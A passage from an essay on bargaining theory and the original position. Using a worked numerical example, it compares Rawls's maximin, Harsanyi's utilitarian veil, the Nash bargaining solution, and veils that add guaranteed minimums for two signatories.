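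B would face this strain under Harsanyi's framing, because it would get nothing from the agreement and could get 4 units by leaving. In the example, maximin also creates a strain, because A gets 28.6 and could get 40 by leaving. If the two scales are comparable, A has more to gain by leaving than B does under Harsanyi's framing. Rawls could reply that A's fallback may be an unfair advantage. If so, A has a moral reason to stay, but A may not accept it.

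In a simulation, a modelled party chooses the terms, and its signatory has to comply with them. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* notes that critics who worry about what the parties will find when the veil lifts assume that the parties go on to live in the resulting society. A modelled party doesn't live under the terms it chooses, so it has no reason of its own to avoid harsh ones, and the designer must tell it to consider whether its signatory could bear them.

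Rawls also wanted a just society to be stable, meaning that people who grow up under its principles come to support them. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that people keep only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. The Nash solution has this weakness. If B later improves its fallback from 4 to 16, it does better by leaving than by keeping its 14 units, so it demands a new bargain, and the Nash solution moves to equal shares. An agreement that both signatories considered fair could survive the change.

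A veil does not guarantee that signatories will see its result as fair. Kis points out that in real life people know their situation and can exploit it. Principles chosen behind a veil will therefore restrain only people who already care about others' interests and are willing to accept moral limits on pursuing their own. He suggests that such people use the veil as a test, accepting a principle as just if self-interested parties would have chosen it from a fair position. Many participants in the harvesting experiments stood by a choice they had made behind a veil to help the worst-off, but signatories may not share their idea of fairness.

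Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational choice and the original position*, argue that in Rawls's and Harsanyi's theories a principle is justified because it would be rational for a chooser to adopt it under specified conditions, not because anyone consents to it. On their reading, those conditions are part of the justification. This avoids Dworkin's objection but leaves open why a real person should care what that chooser would do.

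According to an AI-generated abstract of Gaus and Thrasher's chapter, the choice must be recognisably impartial, and actual people must be able to verify that the resulting principles are rational. These requirements are in tension because making the chooser more abstract helps with impartiality but makes it harder for people to see the choice as their own. The abstract suggests that Rawls's early work, which modelled strategic interaction between the parties, may better preserve the connection between actual people and the choice.

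If the second requirement means that each signatory must find the result rational for itself, A can check every step of the maximin calculation and still find that the conclusion is rational only for someone who doesn't know they are A. B can say the same about Harsanyi's framing. Both can see that the Nash solution is better for them than no agreement, but neither has to regard it as impartial.

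Signatories with even odds of occupying either position have a better basis for agreeing. Before they learn their positions, each can see that Harsanyi's framing is rational for it, and their shared uncertainty also makes the choice impartial. The one that ends up in B's position can still see why it signed. Whether this is enough depends on whether it treats its past reasons as binding, as someone does who pays up after losing a fair bet even though they would be better off keeping the money.

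### A veil with a guaranteed minimum

Signatories who like some features of a veil could add a guarantee that neither ends up below its disagreement point. The modelled parties would then choose only among divisions that give A between four tenths and nine tenths of the resource. Within that range, the utilitarian rule gives A 90 and B 4, while maximin gives A 40 and B 24.

The guarantee makes both framings acceptable in the weak sense that nobody loses by signing. But B gains nothing from the utilitarian version and A gains nothing from maximin, so a legal bill of 1 unit would be enough to make B refuse the first or A refuse the second.

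The signatories could instead guarantee each party a fraction of its largest possible gain over the disagreement point, which is 50 for A and 20 for B.

| Guaranteed fraction of the largest possible gain | Utilitarian rule: A and B | Maximin: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 and 4 | 40 and 24 |
| One fifth | 80 and 8 | 50 and 20 |
| Two fifths | 70 and 12 | 60 and 16 |
| One half | 65 and 14 | 65 and 14 |

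As the guarantee rises, fewer outcomes remain to choose from under the veiled rule. At one half, only the Nash solution meets both guarantees, so the choice of rule makes no difference. Below that, A and B both gain from either rule, but A wants a low guarantee with the utilitarian rule and B wants a low guarantee with maximin, so they again have to bargain over the terms with full knowledge of who they are.

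The guarantee is more useful to signatories who do not yet know their positions. With even odds of either position, each expects 50 from Harsanyi's framing without a guarantee and 47 with one that protects only the disagreement point, compared with 39.5 from the Nash solution. The guarantee lowers each signatory's expected utility by 3 but removes the risk of ending up worse off than if it had never signed. The signatory in B's position then gains nothing by leaving, although it may still demand better terms if nobody enforces the agreement.

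The designer must decide how to apply the guarantee. Parties behind a thin veil can see both fallbacks without knowing which is theirs, so they can take the guarantee into account when they choose. Parties behind the thick veil can't see the fallbacks, so someone outside the deliberation would have to calculate the minimum and adjust the parties' result. That would bring back facts that Rawls deliberately excluded.

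A guarantee can also encourage the signatories to build up their fallbacks before they sign, even more than the Nash solution does. Under maximin with a guarantee, A gets exactly its disagreement utility, so each unit it adds to its fallback raises its payoff by a full unit, compared with half a unit under the Nash solution. B has the same incentive under the utilitarian rule. The signatories could use their fallbacks as of an earlier date, but after several decades it may be impossible to tell what A or B would have had on its own.
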